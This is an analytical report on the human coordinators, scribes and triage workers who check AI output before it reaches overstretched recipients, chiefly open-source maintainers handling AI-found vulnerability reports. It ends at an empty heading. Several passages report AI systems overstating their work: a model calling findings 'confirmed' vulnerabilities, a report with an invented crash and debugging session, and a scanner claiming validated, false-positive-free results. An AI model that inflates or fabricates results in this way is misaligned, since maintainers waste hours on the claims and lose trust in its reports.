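# Human intermediaries between high-volume AI systems and overstretched institutions

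## What these intermediaries do and whom they serve

AI systems now produce vulnerability reports, clinical notes, legal intake records and abuse alerts that somebody else has to act on. For example, a software project has to repair the flaw, and a clinician has to sign the note. Often a person or small team first checks the output, explains it and passes on the part worth acting on. These intermediaries include disclosure coordinators, scribes, intake paralegals and analysts. Their jobs are older than the AI systems, but the volume is new, because the systems can produce material faster than many recipients can read it.

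In a typical case, Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, found a possible memory error in libexpat, a widely used library that reads XML files. Anthropic logged the finding on 20 March 2026. Its public record, *ANT-2026-X3EB6DN3 · libexpat/libexpat*, describes a crafted document with deeply nested declarations that makes the library write four bytes past the end of a 264-byte buffer. An attacker might use that to crash a program or perhaps run code in it. The security firm Trail of Bits examined the finding, judged it real and of high severity, and reported it to the project.

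The project had little capacity to handle it. Three days before Anthropic logged the error, Expat had put a banner at the top of its change log describing itself as "UNDERSTAFFED and WITHOUT FUNDING" and asking for skilled C developers (Expat, 2026). According to *libexpat now funded by the City of Munich for up to 6 months* (Pipping, 2026), the maintainer, Sebastian Pipping, had fitted the work around a regular job as a software engineer for much of ten years.

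Trail of Bits did more than forward a report. Pipping (2026), in *Expat 2.8.2 released, fixes 13 vulnerabilities*, credits the firm's engineer Alessandro Gario, together with Anthropic and the contributor Matthew Fernandez, with both reporting and fixing the flaw. The fix also corrects the diagnosis. Anthropic's report blamed a block of memory called m_groupConnector, but the change that closed the hole leaves the size check on that block as it was and adds one for a different block, scaffIndex, which two parts of the parser share. The model was right that the library broke and apparently wrong about where. The maintainer rated the severity medium, a step below the rating that both Claude and Trail of Bits had given. Anthropic dates the patch to 19 June and published the details on 17 August. (Its timeline also has the maintainer acknowledging the report on 21 May, a week before the date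 it gives for sending it, so one of those labels must be loose.)

In this case Anthropic and its model are the *source*, meaning the AI system that produces the output and the organisation running it. Trail of Bits is the *intermediary*, the person or team that checks, explains and passes on the output. The libexpat project is the *recipient*, which must act on it. An item that nobody has yet checked is a *candidate*. A recipient is a *fragile institution* when its staff, money or time is so limited that extra input can displace its main work. libexpat fits this definition well. With the June release, Pipping announced a "security vacation", during which the project would accept no new vulnerability reports until 1 August. LWN, a news site covering Linux and free software, reported a similar strain in 2025 at libxml2, the other well-known XML library. Its unpaid maintainer, Nick Wellnhofer,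 was spending several hours a week on security issues and considered that unsustainable.

### Four jobs

The first job is to *filter*, usually called triage, which means sorting incoming items by whether they are real, how serious they are and who should handle them. At Anthropic, staff or an outside firm reproduce the problem, reassess its severity and look for an existing fix before writing to the maintainers. This saves the recipients time. CNCF, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which supports open-source projects such as Kubernetes, says evaluating a single low-quality report takes hours to days. Duplicates also take time, even when the flaw is real. When Cullen and Jaconski wrote up a set of flaws in the network program dnsmasq in May 2026, they thanked four separate reporters for finding the same one.

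An intermediary can also *add context*. A machine may describe accurately what a piece of code does and still misjudge whether it matters. CNCF gives the example of software that already requires full administrator rights. A report that such a program can take privileged actions does not show a vulnerability. Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson (2026) go further in *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI*, arguing that no outsider can rate a recipient's risk, since outsiders do not know how the recipient has deployed the software or what runs alongside it. An intermediary can therefore supply a working demonstration, a plain explanation and a proposed repair, but the final rating belongs to whoever bears the risk.

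Finders and recipients want different things from a report, so part of adding context is filling in details that the finder left out. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined a related kind of report, on flaws in AI systems themselves. It compared 12 reporting systems, whose forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields, and consulted 49 experts. Reporters wanted simple forms, while recipients wanted enough detail to triage.

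An intermediary can also *set the pace*. In security, the basic tool for this is the disclosure window, the agreed period between the private report and publication. Ninety days has been a common length, and Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* keeps that length for reports made before the end of 2026. For reports from 1 January 2027, the company aims to publish after 30 days if the flaw is critical or high in severity and after 45 days otherwise, or as soon as a patch is out. The company also commits to not sending one project a large batch of reports without first trying to agree on a rate that the maintainer can sustain. Flaws that attackers are already exploiting are exempt.

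The last job is to *follow up*, which means answering the maintainer's questions, testing the repair and noticing when nobody replies. Under the same policy, Anthropic may grant 14 more days to a maintainer who is making progress, and it aims to bring in an external coordinator after 15 days of silence. Gario's contribution to the libexpat fix was follow-up work.

Few intermediaries do all four. A scribe, for example, does little to set the pace, because each visit produces one note and the clinic decides how many visits to schedule.

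### Where the roles came from

The *disclosure coordinator* passes information about a security flaw between those who found it and those who can fix it. The role dates from 1988, when the Morris worm spread across the early internet in November and DARPA (1988), the American defence research agency, announced a Computer Emergency Response Team on 13 December, with a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. That centre, CERT/CC, has coordinated the disclosure of vulnerabilities ever since. *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) defines the practice as a process for reducing the adversary's advantage while a flaw is being mitigated. In practice, that means privately telling those who can fix the flaw and telling the public later. CERT/CC's *Understanding CVD* names five roles: the finder, the reporter who notifies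 the vendor, the vendor who made or maintains the product, the deployer who installs the fix, and the coordinator. One organisation can hold several roles, and CERT/CC has at times held each of the five. People have mostly called in a coordinator for difficult cases, such as a novice reporter, a flaw that affects many vendors at once, or a dispute over whether the flaw is real. Commercial firms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd later began running reward programmes for vendors. Aniszczyk and colleagues point out that all of this rested on the assumption that finders worked at human speed.

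A *human scribe* writes a clinician's note or corrects a draft of it. Before software could do this work, typists transcribed doctors' dictation, and from the 1970s some American emergency departments placed a trained scribe in the room to write while the doctor examined the patient. Scribes became much more common after hospitals moved to electronic records, which left doctors typing through their appointments. An AI scribe is software that records the visit and drafts the note, but a human scribe or the clinician still has to compare the draft with what happened.

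The *legal aid triage worker* decides what happens to a request for free legal help. American legal aid offices began giving paralegals this work in the late 1960s and the 1970s, and telephone hotlines spread it from the 1980s. The worker asks about income, checks that the office does not already represent the other side, identifies the legal problem from the caller's account and looks for deadlines such as a court date. The worker then sends the caller to a lawyer, another organisation or self-help material. Offices have never had enough lawyers for everyone who qualifies, so intake has always involved rationing help. For *Innovating for Access*, Behnke (2026) interviewed legal aid staff, technology vendors and other experts in the autumn of 2025 and found that some offices had built or were building AI tools for intake, while others did not know where to begin.

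A *clearinghouse analyst* works at a central desk that collects reports from many senders and forwards each to the authority that can act on it. In child protection, the main American example is the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a private non-profit that opened its CyberTipline in 1998. Federal law requires online platforms to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline once they know of it. Analysts try to identify and locate the people involved, decide which reports need action first, and determine which police force has jurisdiction. Automated detection has changed what the desk receives, but police units still investigate case by case.

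### Inside the recipient or outside it

An intermediary can work for the source, for the recipient or for a third party.

Trail of Bits is an independent company, but it was working for the source when it handled the libexpat flaw. Anthropic had engaged it, as one of six outside firms, to triage Claude's findings. Under a similar arrangement with OpenAI, the firm's engineers take the output of OpenAI's models to maintainers. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) counts 64 proposed code changes and 51 filed issues across 19 projects in the first week. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) presents the human review as a way to reduce the load on maintainers. Intermediaries in this position see everything the model produces and can discard the bad items early. However, they work for the organisation whose findings they judge, which affects how far a recipient should trust them.

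Large software companies such as Cisco and Microsoft employ their own intermediaries, in product security incident response teams that receive outside reports and route them to the right engineers. Small projects have no such team. CNCF suggests that an overwhelmed project hire a reward-programme company for a first pass through the reports. Without that help, the maintainer does the intermediary's work as well as the repairs. In *Security* (2026), a notice to the dnsmasq mailing list, the project's maintainer, Simon Kelley, described a couple of months of handling bug reports, weeding out duplicates ("so many duplicates!") and sorting the rest. CERT/CC was helping with the same flaws by coordinating the vendors that ship dnsmasq in their products, but Kelley still had to sort the reports.

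CERT/CC and the CyberTipline are third parties. Two more such bodies, though neither is purely a go-between, appeared in software security in 2026. The Linux Foundation launched Akrites, a shared response team with a single disclosure process for critical open-source software. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are among the companies behind it, so sources help to staff and fund it. In July the US government announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for AI-discovered flaws. According to The Record, it sits in the Treasury Department. Gold Eagle also uses AI to look for flaws itself.

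These positions determine whom an intermediary answers to. A scribe works inside the recipient and, even when a staffing company pays the wage, takes instructions from the clinician, who reads and signs the note and is responsible for it. If the draft lists the left knee but the patient pointed to the right one, the scribe can ask someone down the corridor. The legal aid triage worker also works inside the institution and is bound by the office's rules on whom it may help.

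A coordinator usually works outside the recipient's organization and cannot instruct anyone. Gario could offer Pipping a patch but could not make Pipping merge it, and when the two sides rate severity differently, Anthropic's policy is generally to defer to the maintainer. Unlike a scribe, a coordinator can publish once the disclosure window closes, whether or not the recipient has finished. It therefore answers to whoever engaged it, to the recipient, who can stop replying, and to the software's users, who are at risk if the flaw stays open or if the details come out too soon. CERT/CC calls the coordinator "a relay or information broker" and says its relative neutrality can help in a dispute. A firm hired by one of the parties has a weaker claim to that neutrality. An outside coordinator also cannot see the recipient's backlog and has to ask about it or guess.

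### Two measures of a filter

Two fractions describe how well a filter works. The *share confirmed*, which statisticians call precision, is the fraction of checked items that turn out to be real. *Sensitivity* is the fraction of all real items that the filter lets through. Suppose a model produces 1,000 candidates, 200 of them real, and the checkers make no mistakes.

| Filter | Items let through and checked | Real among them | Real items lost | Share confirmed | Sensitivity |
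|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 200 | 0 | 20% | 100% |
| Loose | 500 | 190 | 10 | 38% | 95% |
| Strict | 120 | 108 | 92 | 90% | 54% |

With the strict filter, the recipient receives only 12 false alarms and will probably think well of the sender. But the filter also discards 92 real problems, which the recipient never learns about. Which filter is better depends on how much harm false alarms and missed problems cause, and that differs greatly between a minor software bug and a child in danger.

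The share of candidates confirmed is much easier to measure than sensitivity, because checking produces it as a by-product. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had counted 37,966 candidates from its models. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. Anthropic calls this figure the true positive rate, and it includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). The share of reports that a maintainer finds useful is therefore likely to be lower. The figure also cannot be applied to the 31,590 candidates that the firms had not reviewed, because Anthropic gives priority to findings of high and critical severity, so the reviewed candidates are not a random sample. Anthropic publishes no figure for sensitivity. To estimate it, someone would have to recheck a sample of what the filter had rejected or set aside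 and count the real flaws.

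## Estimating how much a recipient can absorb

A dozen false alarms can be a nuisance or a crisis, depending on how much time the recipient has. A sender can estimate which it will be before sending anything, using three numbers: the reports already arriving each week, the hours each one takes, and the hours the recipient has for them each week. Dividing the available hours by the hours per report gives the recipient's capacity, the number of reports it can finish in a week.

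Suppose a project's maintainers have 30 hours a week for security reports and spend three hours on each, so they can finish ten a week. If 12 arrive each week, the backlog grows by two, which hardly anyone would notice in the first month. After half a year, 52 reports are waiting, and a new one waits more than five weeks, longer than the 30-day window that Anthropic plans for serious flaws. The maintainers could take the serious reports first, but they have to read each report to find out whether it is serious.

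Queues also build up below full capacity, because reports come in bursts. In the simplest textbook model, with one worker, random arrivals and random working times, the average number of items waiting or in progress is r/(1 − r), where r is the share of capacity in use. That is one item at 50%, four at 80% and 19 at 95%. A security team is not a single worker, so its exact figures will differ, but its queue also grows steeply near full capacity. A recipient who seems busy but coping may therefore have no room for a large batch.

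### curl from 2019 to 2026

curl, a program and code library for transferring data over the internet, has unusually good public figures. It runs on billions of devices, and its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has written about its security reports for years. In April 2019 the project set up its bug bounty, which paid people for reporting real flaws. Over the next five and a half years it received 477 reports, about six a month by the count of Stenberg (2024), in *curl bug-bounty stats*. The team confirmed 73 of them (15.4%) as vulnerabilities. Another 92 were ordinary bugs and 311 were neither. It typically took the team 36 hours to conclude that a reported problem was a security problem.

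Stenberg noted that the worst reports in those years were the quickest to dismiss, often within a few minutes. Reports that were long, well written and wrong took more time, and he warned that enough of them could force the team to halt its other work. In spring 2025, six years into the bounty, a post under his handle, bagder, still listed zero reports in the queue.

Reports that take a lot of time to assess became more common during 2025. By July, about two reports were arriving each week, and only about 5% had turned out to be genuine (Stenberg 2025, *Death by a thousand slops*). Each report occupied three or four of the seven people on the security team for between half an hour and three hours apiece. That is 1.5 to 12 person-hours per report, or 3 to 24 in an average week.

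Stenberg works on curl full time and could handle that. His six colleagues do not, and he guessed that they might each have only three hours a week for the whole project, or 18 hours in total. If two or three of them joined him on every report, an average week's reports took between 2 and all 18 of those hours. Eight reports had come in during the week before he wrote. A sender who judged the security team's capacity by its seven members would have badly overestimated it.

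Stenberg said that less than 5% of reports across 2025 were confirmed. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026 and moved its reporting from HackerOne to the code-hosting site GitHub. It returned to HackerOne in March but did not resume payments. By April the share of reports confirmed had recovered to 15 or 16%, and Stenberg wrote that "slop", confident machine-written reports of nonexistent flaws, had stopped being a problem.

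Removing the reward probably put off some of the people who had been sending slop. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because better models came into use in the same months. When Stenberg informally polled other projects, maintainers of more than two dozen, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same rise in volume and quality, which a change in curl's rules would not have caused.

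The better reports increased the workload. By 26 May, more than one was arriving each day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026). The post also describes this as double the 2025 rate, so reports must have been arriving faster than two a week late that year. The share confirmed as vulnerabilities was about the same as before the slop, but about 43% of reports in 2026 described a bug that was not a vulnerability, up from 19% in the bounty's first years. Together, these two groups meant that nearly 60% of reports called for some repair, up from about 35%. With the higher volume, the number of such reports rose from about two a month to roughly 18.

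Good reports also take longer to handle. For each one, Stenberg verifies the claim and judges its importance. If the claim is correct, he also writes a patch, works out when the bug entered the code, drafts a public advisory and corresponds with the reporter throughout. In his October slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) estimated that each issue takes hours to days, although the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the flaw.

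Intermediaries added to the pile too. In early June an engineer from Trail of Bits finished a week of looking for flaws in curl, apparently with OpenAI's models, and handed over 22 issues. The team was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability when Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, described the list. By then 18 confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release, up from 13 a week earlier. (That count drops back at each release, so it says more about the pace of work than about a stuck queue.)

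The project accepted no vulnerability reports in July, and the break did the team good. In one October week, reports arrived at about ten a day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. Even at 1.5 hours each, the low end of the 2025 estimate, a week of reports at that rate would take 105 hours. Two days before that letter, Stenberg had described the challenge as "high volume, high quality" and much harder than the slop had been. By November, the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, more than in the first five and a half years of the bounty.

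### Other projects, and other queues

The Linux kernel's private security list went through the same two stages. Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel maintainer quoted by the blogger Willison (2026), remembered the list receiving two or three reports a week two years earlier. This rose to about ten a week, an increase he attributed entirely to slop. Since the start of 2026, the list had received five to ten reports a day, at least eleven times the original rate. Most of these were correct, and the team had brought in more maintainers to handle them.

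OpenSSL's team says the security inbox for its encryption library, which is behind much of the web, now receives roughly 70 messages a month, up from about nine (Poireault, 2026, *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*). The count covers enquiries as well as reports, so it overstates the number of claimed flaws.

Tarreau also noticed that duplicate reports had begun arriving every day, with different people reporting the same bug. In May the kernel's creator, Linus Torvalds, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable" for this reason, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. Reporters who use the same tools find the same bugs, and on a private list they cannot see that someone else has already reported them. Duplicates are also slow to recognise when the reports are long and worded differently.

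Hours per report also vary. Adventures in Nodeland's *Triaging the AI Horde* (2026) describes one person's share of the triage at Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, as 20 to 40 reports a week, almost all written by AI and usually with three to five duplicates. At three hours each, these would take 60 to 120 hours a week. The triager must be spending far less, and works through the reports with an AI agent that also drafts the rebuttals. After accepting too many false reports, this triager now sets a much higher bar and would rather push back too hard than too little. This keeps the queue short but probably also turns away some real flaws.

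Security reports also compete with everything else that maintainers have to read. In *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, Zorz (2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers about pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Respondents estimated that about a quarter of pull requests were low quality or AI-generated, and close to a third on projects with more than 50 contributors. These are estimates from memory, and they may count AI-generated changes that are perfectly good. The difference between large and small projects is more informative. Despite having more people to share the work, large projects had the fastest reported growth in submissions and the most complaints about slow reviews, and their maintainers named burnout as their main worry. The time available for a sender's security reports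 is therefore only what maintainers have left after their other work.

### When a filter pays

Finding possible flaws now costs far less than checking them. Stenberg's October slides include an estimate by Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour of an engineer's time per finding, checking them would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. An intermediary who filters the findings can save the recipient much of that work, but the amount depends on how many findings are real.

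In a hypothetical example, a recipient gets 100 reports and needs three hours to assess each, or 300 hours in all. If 5% are real, it spends 60 hours per real flaw. If an intermediary first filters the reports, letting through 90% of the real ones and 10% of the false ones, the recipient gets an average of 4.5 real and 9.5 false reports, 14 in total. It then spends 42 hours, or about nine per real flaw, but the filter makes it miss half a real flaw on average.

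If 70% of the reports are real, the same filter lets through 63 real ones and 3 false ones. The recipient still has 66 reports to work through, so it saves only a third of its hours, and it never hears about seven real flaws. The middle row of the table uses 16%, roughly the share that curl confirmed in April 2026.

| Share of reports that are real | Reports passed on | Recipient's hours, without and with the filter | Hours per real flaw, without and with | Real flaws lost | Hours saved per real flaw lost |
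|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 300 → 42 | 60 → 9.3 | 0.5 | 516 |
| 16% | 23 | 300 → 68 | 19 → 4.8 | 1.6 | 145 |
| 70% | 66 | 300 → 198 | 4.3 → 3.1 | 7 | 15 |

If p is the share of reports that are real, s the filter's sensitivity and f the fraction of false reports that slip through, the filter passes on a fraction sp + f(1 − p) of the reports it receives. With the values above, that is 0.1 + 0.8p, so the saving shrinks as the share of real reports rises. A perfect filter would save only the time the recipient would have spent on false reports, which is 90 hours when 70% of reports are real. The imperfect filter saves 102 hours, but 21 of those come from discarding reports of real flaws.

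The last column of the table is a rough test of whether the filter is worth having. At 5% real, the recipient gains 516 hours of maintainers' time for each flaw it loses, a good trade unless the flaw is a terrible one. At 70% it gains about 15 hours, and few projects would knowingly give up a real vulnerability for that. (None of this counts the intermediary's own time.)

The example also leaves out repairs. Suppose each real flaw takes another five hours for a patch and an advisory. If 70% of reports are real, the filter then saves 21% of the total work instead of 34%. A quarter of that saving is repair work that the seven discarded flaws still need.

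An intermediary could instead filter nothing but attach a working demonstration and a draft patch to every report, cutting the recipient's time per report from three hours to two. This saves 100 hours. If only 5% of the reports are real, the filter is much better, saving 258 hours. If 70% are real, the demonstrations and patches save about as much time as the filter, without discarding any real flaws. Filtering therefore spares the recipient junk but helps little with a large volume of true findings. For those, the recipient needs ready-made fixes, a slower pace of reports or more people.

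It is not always obvious which situation a recipient is in, because that depends on which reports count as real. On 5 November 2026 the curl team received a single email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that the project had asked to join. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five as vulnerabilities (11.1%). It classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as no bug at all. The remaining claim had the problem backwards, and its suggested change would have introduced the flaw it warned about.

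Vulnerabilities made up 11% of the batch, so a strict filter would have spared the security team most of it. But 41 of the 45 findings (91%) were problems that needed fixing, and 11 of the bugs were still open when Stenberg wrote. A filter could have moved the 36 ordinary bugs to a less urgent queue, but the maintainers would still have had to fix them. The curl team had also recently raised its bar for low-severity vulnerabilities, so more of the batch would probably have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier.

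None of the three remedies for true findings fully solves the problem. Some of OSS Scanner's draft patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through the long report and write the fix, so assuming that a draft patch saves one hour per report may be optimistic. Pacing protects a recipient from bursts. Stenberg, for example, passed the 45 findings to the curl team over several days to soften the impact. But if findings arrive faster on average than the recipient can handle them, pacing only moves the queue to the sender.

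More staff would increase a recipient's capacity. OpenSSL's executive director argues for adding people in *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People* (Caswell, 2026), and the kernel's security team has done so. Paying for them is harder. During curl's July closure, only customers with support contracts could get help with security problems. That might have persuaded worried companies to buy a contract, but according to Stenberg, none did.

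A project also cannot easily refuse to deal with minor flaws. The curl team discussed dismissing every low-severity report, but the CVE programme, which runs the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, has an appeals process. If curl declined to list a real vulnerability, Stenberg expected somebody else to list it. The team instead began handling low- and medium-severity reports in public on 26 October. Stenberg concedes that this does not reduce the work per report, but he hopes more people will share it. Handling reports in public also gives attackers a slightly longer head start on those flaws.

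### Signs of overload

A sender who cannot get the three numbers can still look for signs that a recipient is over its limit. One sign is an *ageing backlog*, where the oldest unassessed report gets older each week, or a team that used to decide within days now takes weeks. The length of the queue means little by itself, since 50 open reports may be normal for a big project. Since the October change at curl, outsiders can check the backlog's age without asking, because maintainers tag every unassessed public report "vuln:ASSESS" and the tracker shows how long each has been waiting.

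Recipients also tighten their rules before they stop accepting submissions altogether. GitHub now requires a working proof of concept with every report to its own bounty programme. curl limits each contributor to two open pull requests. Slow reviews can drive away good reporters too. Shubham Shah, an established security researcher, said he had lost the will to report to certain programmes after a decade of contributing to them.

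*Closed channels* are harder to miss. Curl and libexpat closed theirs in July, and several other projects followed curl's lead. The curl maintainers used the time to review changes waiting in the queue, fill gaps in the documentation and return to code they had been neglecting, which shows how far the reports had displaced their main work. A sender who finds a channel closed does best to hold the findings until it reopens. Stenberg ignored a report that someone emailed to his private address in July.

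*Resignations* are a late sign of overload, and they make it worse. In an older survey described in Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real*, 22% of maintainers had quit one of their projects and another 36% had considered it. Competing priorities in life and work were the most common reason, ahead of burnout, so not every resignation is a sign of overload. But each one reduces the hours available to the project. Suppose the 30 hours a week in the earlier example come from three maintainers working ten hours each, and one leaves. Capacity falls from ten reports a week to fewer than seven. With 12 still arriving, the backlog grows by more than five a week instead of two.

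## Checking AI-found security flaws before reporting them

A disclosure coordinator can reduce the number of reports maintainers have to review by checking each AI finding before sending it. The coordinator reproduces the fault, looks for duplicates, compares the finding with the project's documentation and threat model, judges its severity and writes the report. A mistake at any step can lead the coordinator to send a false report or discard a real flaw.

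Anthropic publishes figures for most of this process. Its six outside firms check some of the findings, and Anthropic sends many others straight to maintainers, in some cases because the maintainers asked for them unchecked. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard showed these counts on 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw that the models produced |
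| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | About 17% of the candidates |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Bugs that a firm judged real, including duplicates and bugs the maintainer is unlikely to fix |
| Reported after review | 1,862 | Reports that went out after a firm's check |
| Reported directly | 3,225 | Reports without a firm's check, which may include false positives |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports to which a maintainer has responded in some way |
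| Patched | 629 | Flaws for which a fix landed after the report |

The firms rejected only 367 of the findings they reviewed. At three hours per false report, as in the earlier example, this saved maintainers about 1,100 hours. That is modest for a programme that has reported flaws to 680 projects. If checking helps maintainers much more than that, the rest of the benefit must come from the other steps.

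Anthropic and the firms also confirmed 4,147 more findings than they reported after review. Some of these are duplicates or bugs that nobody will fix. Others are real and still waiting to be reported, because Anthropic and the firms lack the capacity to report them all. Of the 5,087 reports sent, 63% had no outside check, so the firms' 94.2% confirmation rate does not apply to that 63%.

Anthropic considers patches a slower but more reliable measure of impact than confirmations. Maintainers have patched about 12% of the reported flaws so far. This figure does not show how many of the rest they judged unimportant and how many they have not had time to deal with.

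### Reproducing the fault

The coordinator first tries to make the software fail in the way the finding describes. For a memory error, this usually means building the current version, running it on the crafted input and watching for a crash. A faulty permission check may not cause a crash, so the coordinator has to show that someone without permission can do what the check should block.

Machine-written evidence needs this test because a model can make it up. In his October slides, Stenberg analyzes a report to curl in which the faulty function, the crash and the debugging session were all invented. Anyone who had tried to run the example would have quickly discovered this.

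The coordinator's main choice is how much proof to demand. *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck*, by the security auditors at SRLabs, recommends accepting any of three kinds: a minimal reproducer (a small input or program that triggers the fault), a failing test, or an argument that traces a path from untrusted input to a security-sensitive action. Accepting only reproducers would be simpler, but it would exclude some real flaws that appear only with unusual timing or hardware.

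A working reproducer can also mislead. Researchers often write a small program, called a harness, to test a library. If the harness calls the library in a way the library's documentation forbids, the resulting crash comes from a bug in the harness.

*Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on how much reproduction matters. The study collected 120,918 public bug reports, opened between January 2024 and September 2026, from the Linux kernel and 100 other open-source projects drawn at random from popular GitHub repositories. Of these reports, 3,000 involved known or suspected use of AI. In 2,508, AI had helped someone with a bug they had already run into, and in 396 it had found the bug. In the other 96, maintainers only suspected its use.

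The researchers recorded what the AI had done and whether the maintainers judged the bug valid. They analysed the 68,773 reports with a clear verdict, adjusting for the project, the quarter, AI's role, how the bug was found and how complete the report was. The result for each task is an odds ratio, where 1 means no association with a valid verdict. The last column below converts this ratio into the probability of a valid verdict for a report that would otherwise have had a 50% chance of one.

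| What the AI helped with | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Chance of a valid verdict, if otherwise 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction and testing | 2.25 (1.16–4.38) | 69% |
| Diagnosis | 1.42 (1.07–1.87) | 59% |
| Suggesting a fix | 1.36 (1.02–1.82) | 58% |
| Writing the report | 1.05 (0.78–1.41) | 51% |

The results for reproduction and diagnosis remained significant after the researchers corrected for running many statistical tests, but the result for suggested fixes narrowly did not. None of these results proves that the AI's help made the difference, since people who bother to build a test may be more careful reporters anyway, and a bug that does not exist is hard to reproduce. If the second explanation is correct, a coordinator still has just as good a reason to run the test.

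A person still needs to run AI-made reproducers. Maintainers rejected 8 of the 34 that were openly AI-made (23.53%), compared with 5.14% of the others. With only 34 cases, the true rejection rate could be well above or below a quarter, but the gap is too large to be explained by chance.

The study has other weaknesses. A language model, GLM 5.3, labelled the reports, a second model labelled them all again, and three reviewers settled the disagreements by hand. This catches many errors, but the reviewers would not have checked reports where both models made the same mistake. The models could also detect AI use only where somebody had mentioned or suspected it, so the comparison group must contain undisclosed AI-written reports.

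For security work, the larger problem is that the data include only public reports, not the private ones that coordinators send. About two-thirds of the reports came from people who hit a problem while using the software. The odds ratios are therefore only a rough guide to what a coordinator should expect.

### Looking for duplicates

Next, the coordinator searches the project's issue tracker, its recent fixes and their own earlier findings for duplicates. This cannot catch them all, because the coordinator cannot see other people's private reports.

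Coordinators also can't always tell whether two crashes count as the same bug. Crashes in different places may come from one programming mistake, and similar crashes may have separate causes. If the coordinator reports one mistake twice, the maintainer investigates it twice. If the coordinator merges two separate mistakes, the maintainer may fix one and publish an advisory that leads attackers to the other. Official identifiers do not settle the question either, since one of Anthropic's findings in FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program, has two numbers in the CVE catalogue.

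A sender can easily miss duplicates among its own findings, as Anthropic's figures show. Three totals on the dashboard fell between the October and November updates: all reports to maintainers, direct reports and acknowledgements. They fell because Anthropic discovered that many of its reported findings duplicated others and stopped counting them, along with some it had withdrawn. The total for reports sent through outside firms did not fall. This suggests that Anthropic had sent most of the duplicates directly, though new reports could have hidden a drop in the firms' total.

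The firms' confirmed total still includes duplicates of other people's reports, which give the maintainer nothing new to fix.

### Comparing the finding with the documentation and threat model

A project's threat model sets out which attackers the project tries to stop and what it promises to protect. The coordinator checks whether the documentation already covers the behaviour and whether an attacker could reach the code through supported use.

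On 6 May 2026 the curl project received the results of a Claude Mythos scan that someone with access to the model had run on the project's behalf. The scan covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* reports that the curl security team spent several hours on the list and concluded that only one was a vulnerability, of low severity. Three of the other four findings described shortcomings that curl's documentation for programmers already mentions, and the fourth was an ordinary bug.

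The word "confirmed" was the model's own. It had reread the source code for every finding before recording it, which is a reasonable way to check what the code does, but the information needed to judge three of the five was in the documentation. The scan also listed about twenty ordinary bugs with hardly any false positives, so the model was much better at spotting bugs than at telling which were vulnerabilities.

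The November batch from Anthropic's OSS Scanner showed the same weakness on a larger scale. It scored 11% by curl's standard, but would score 91%, close to the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard, if a reviewer counted every real bug as confirmed.

The gap is probably smaller for the findings behind the dashboard figure. The outside firms concentrate on high- and critical-severity findings, whereas OSS Scanner had rated 44 of the 45 low. Curl is also among the most thoroughly examined programs in the world. But the same gap can still occur, because the firms' definition includes real bugs that fall outside a project's threat model or are in code that attackers cannot normally reach.

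Most of the batch was also trivial in practice. Stenberg observes that AI tools tend to find problems no user has ever run into, and he thinks curl could reasonably reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

Sometimes checking a single fact can rule out a finding. Liu and colleagues describe a report from a scanning tool built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Browser-use, a project for automating web browsers. The report included ten findings, a statement that a review by several AI agents had already removed the false positives, and an attack scenario labelled "validated". That attack depended on controlling a web address that the programmers had fixed in the code. Someone who checked where the address came from could have dropped the finding before it reached the project.

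Such cases are common. Among the AI-involved reports that maintainers judged invalid, about a quarter described behaviour that the project intended, and 23% were out of scope. (A report could fall into both groups.)

When a finding is real but outside the threat model, the coordinator can drop it, report it privately as a vulnerability or file it publicly as an ordinary bug. Public filing suits most of curl's 36 ordinary bugs, since it keeps them out of the urgent queue and lets anyone help fix them. But if the coordinator has misjudged one, the public report exposes an unfixed vulnerability to attackers. Documented behaviour can also be dangerous when other software relies on it despite the warning. When the coordinator is unsure, asking the maintainer a short private question is safer than guessing and takes far less of the maintainer's time than a full report.

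Projects may also change their code simply to stop the reports. SRLabs describes a discussion about OpenSC, a widely used smart-card library. A proposed change replaced strcat, an old C function for joining text, and the explanation mentioned that strcat attracted attention from automated tools and the CVE system. Eli Schwartz, who pointed this out on a security mailing list, saw the change as an attempt to reduce the reports and found no sign that the maintainers expected it to make the code much safer.

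### Judging severity

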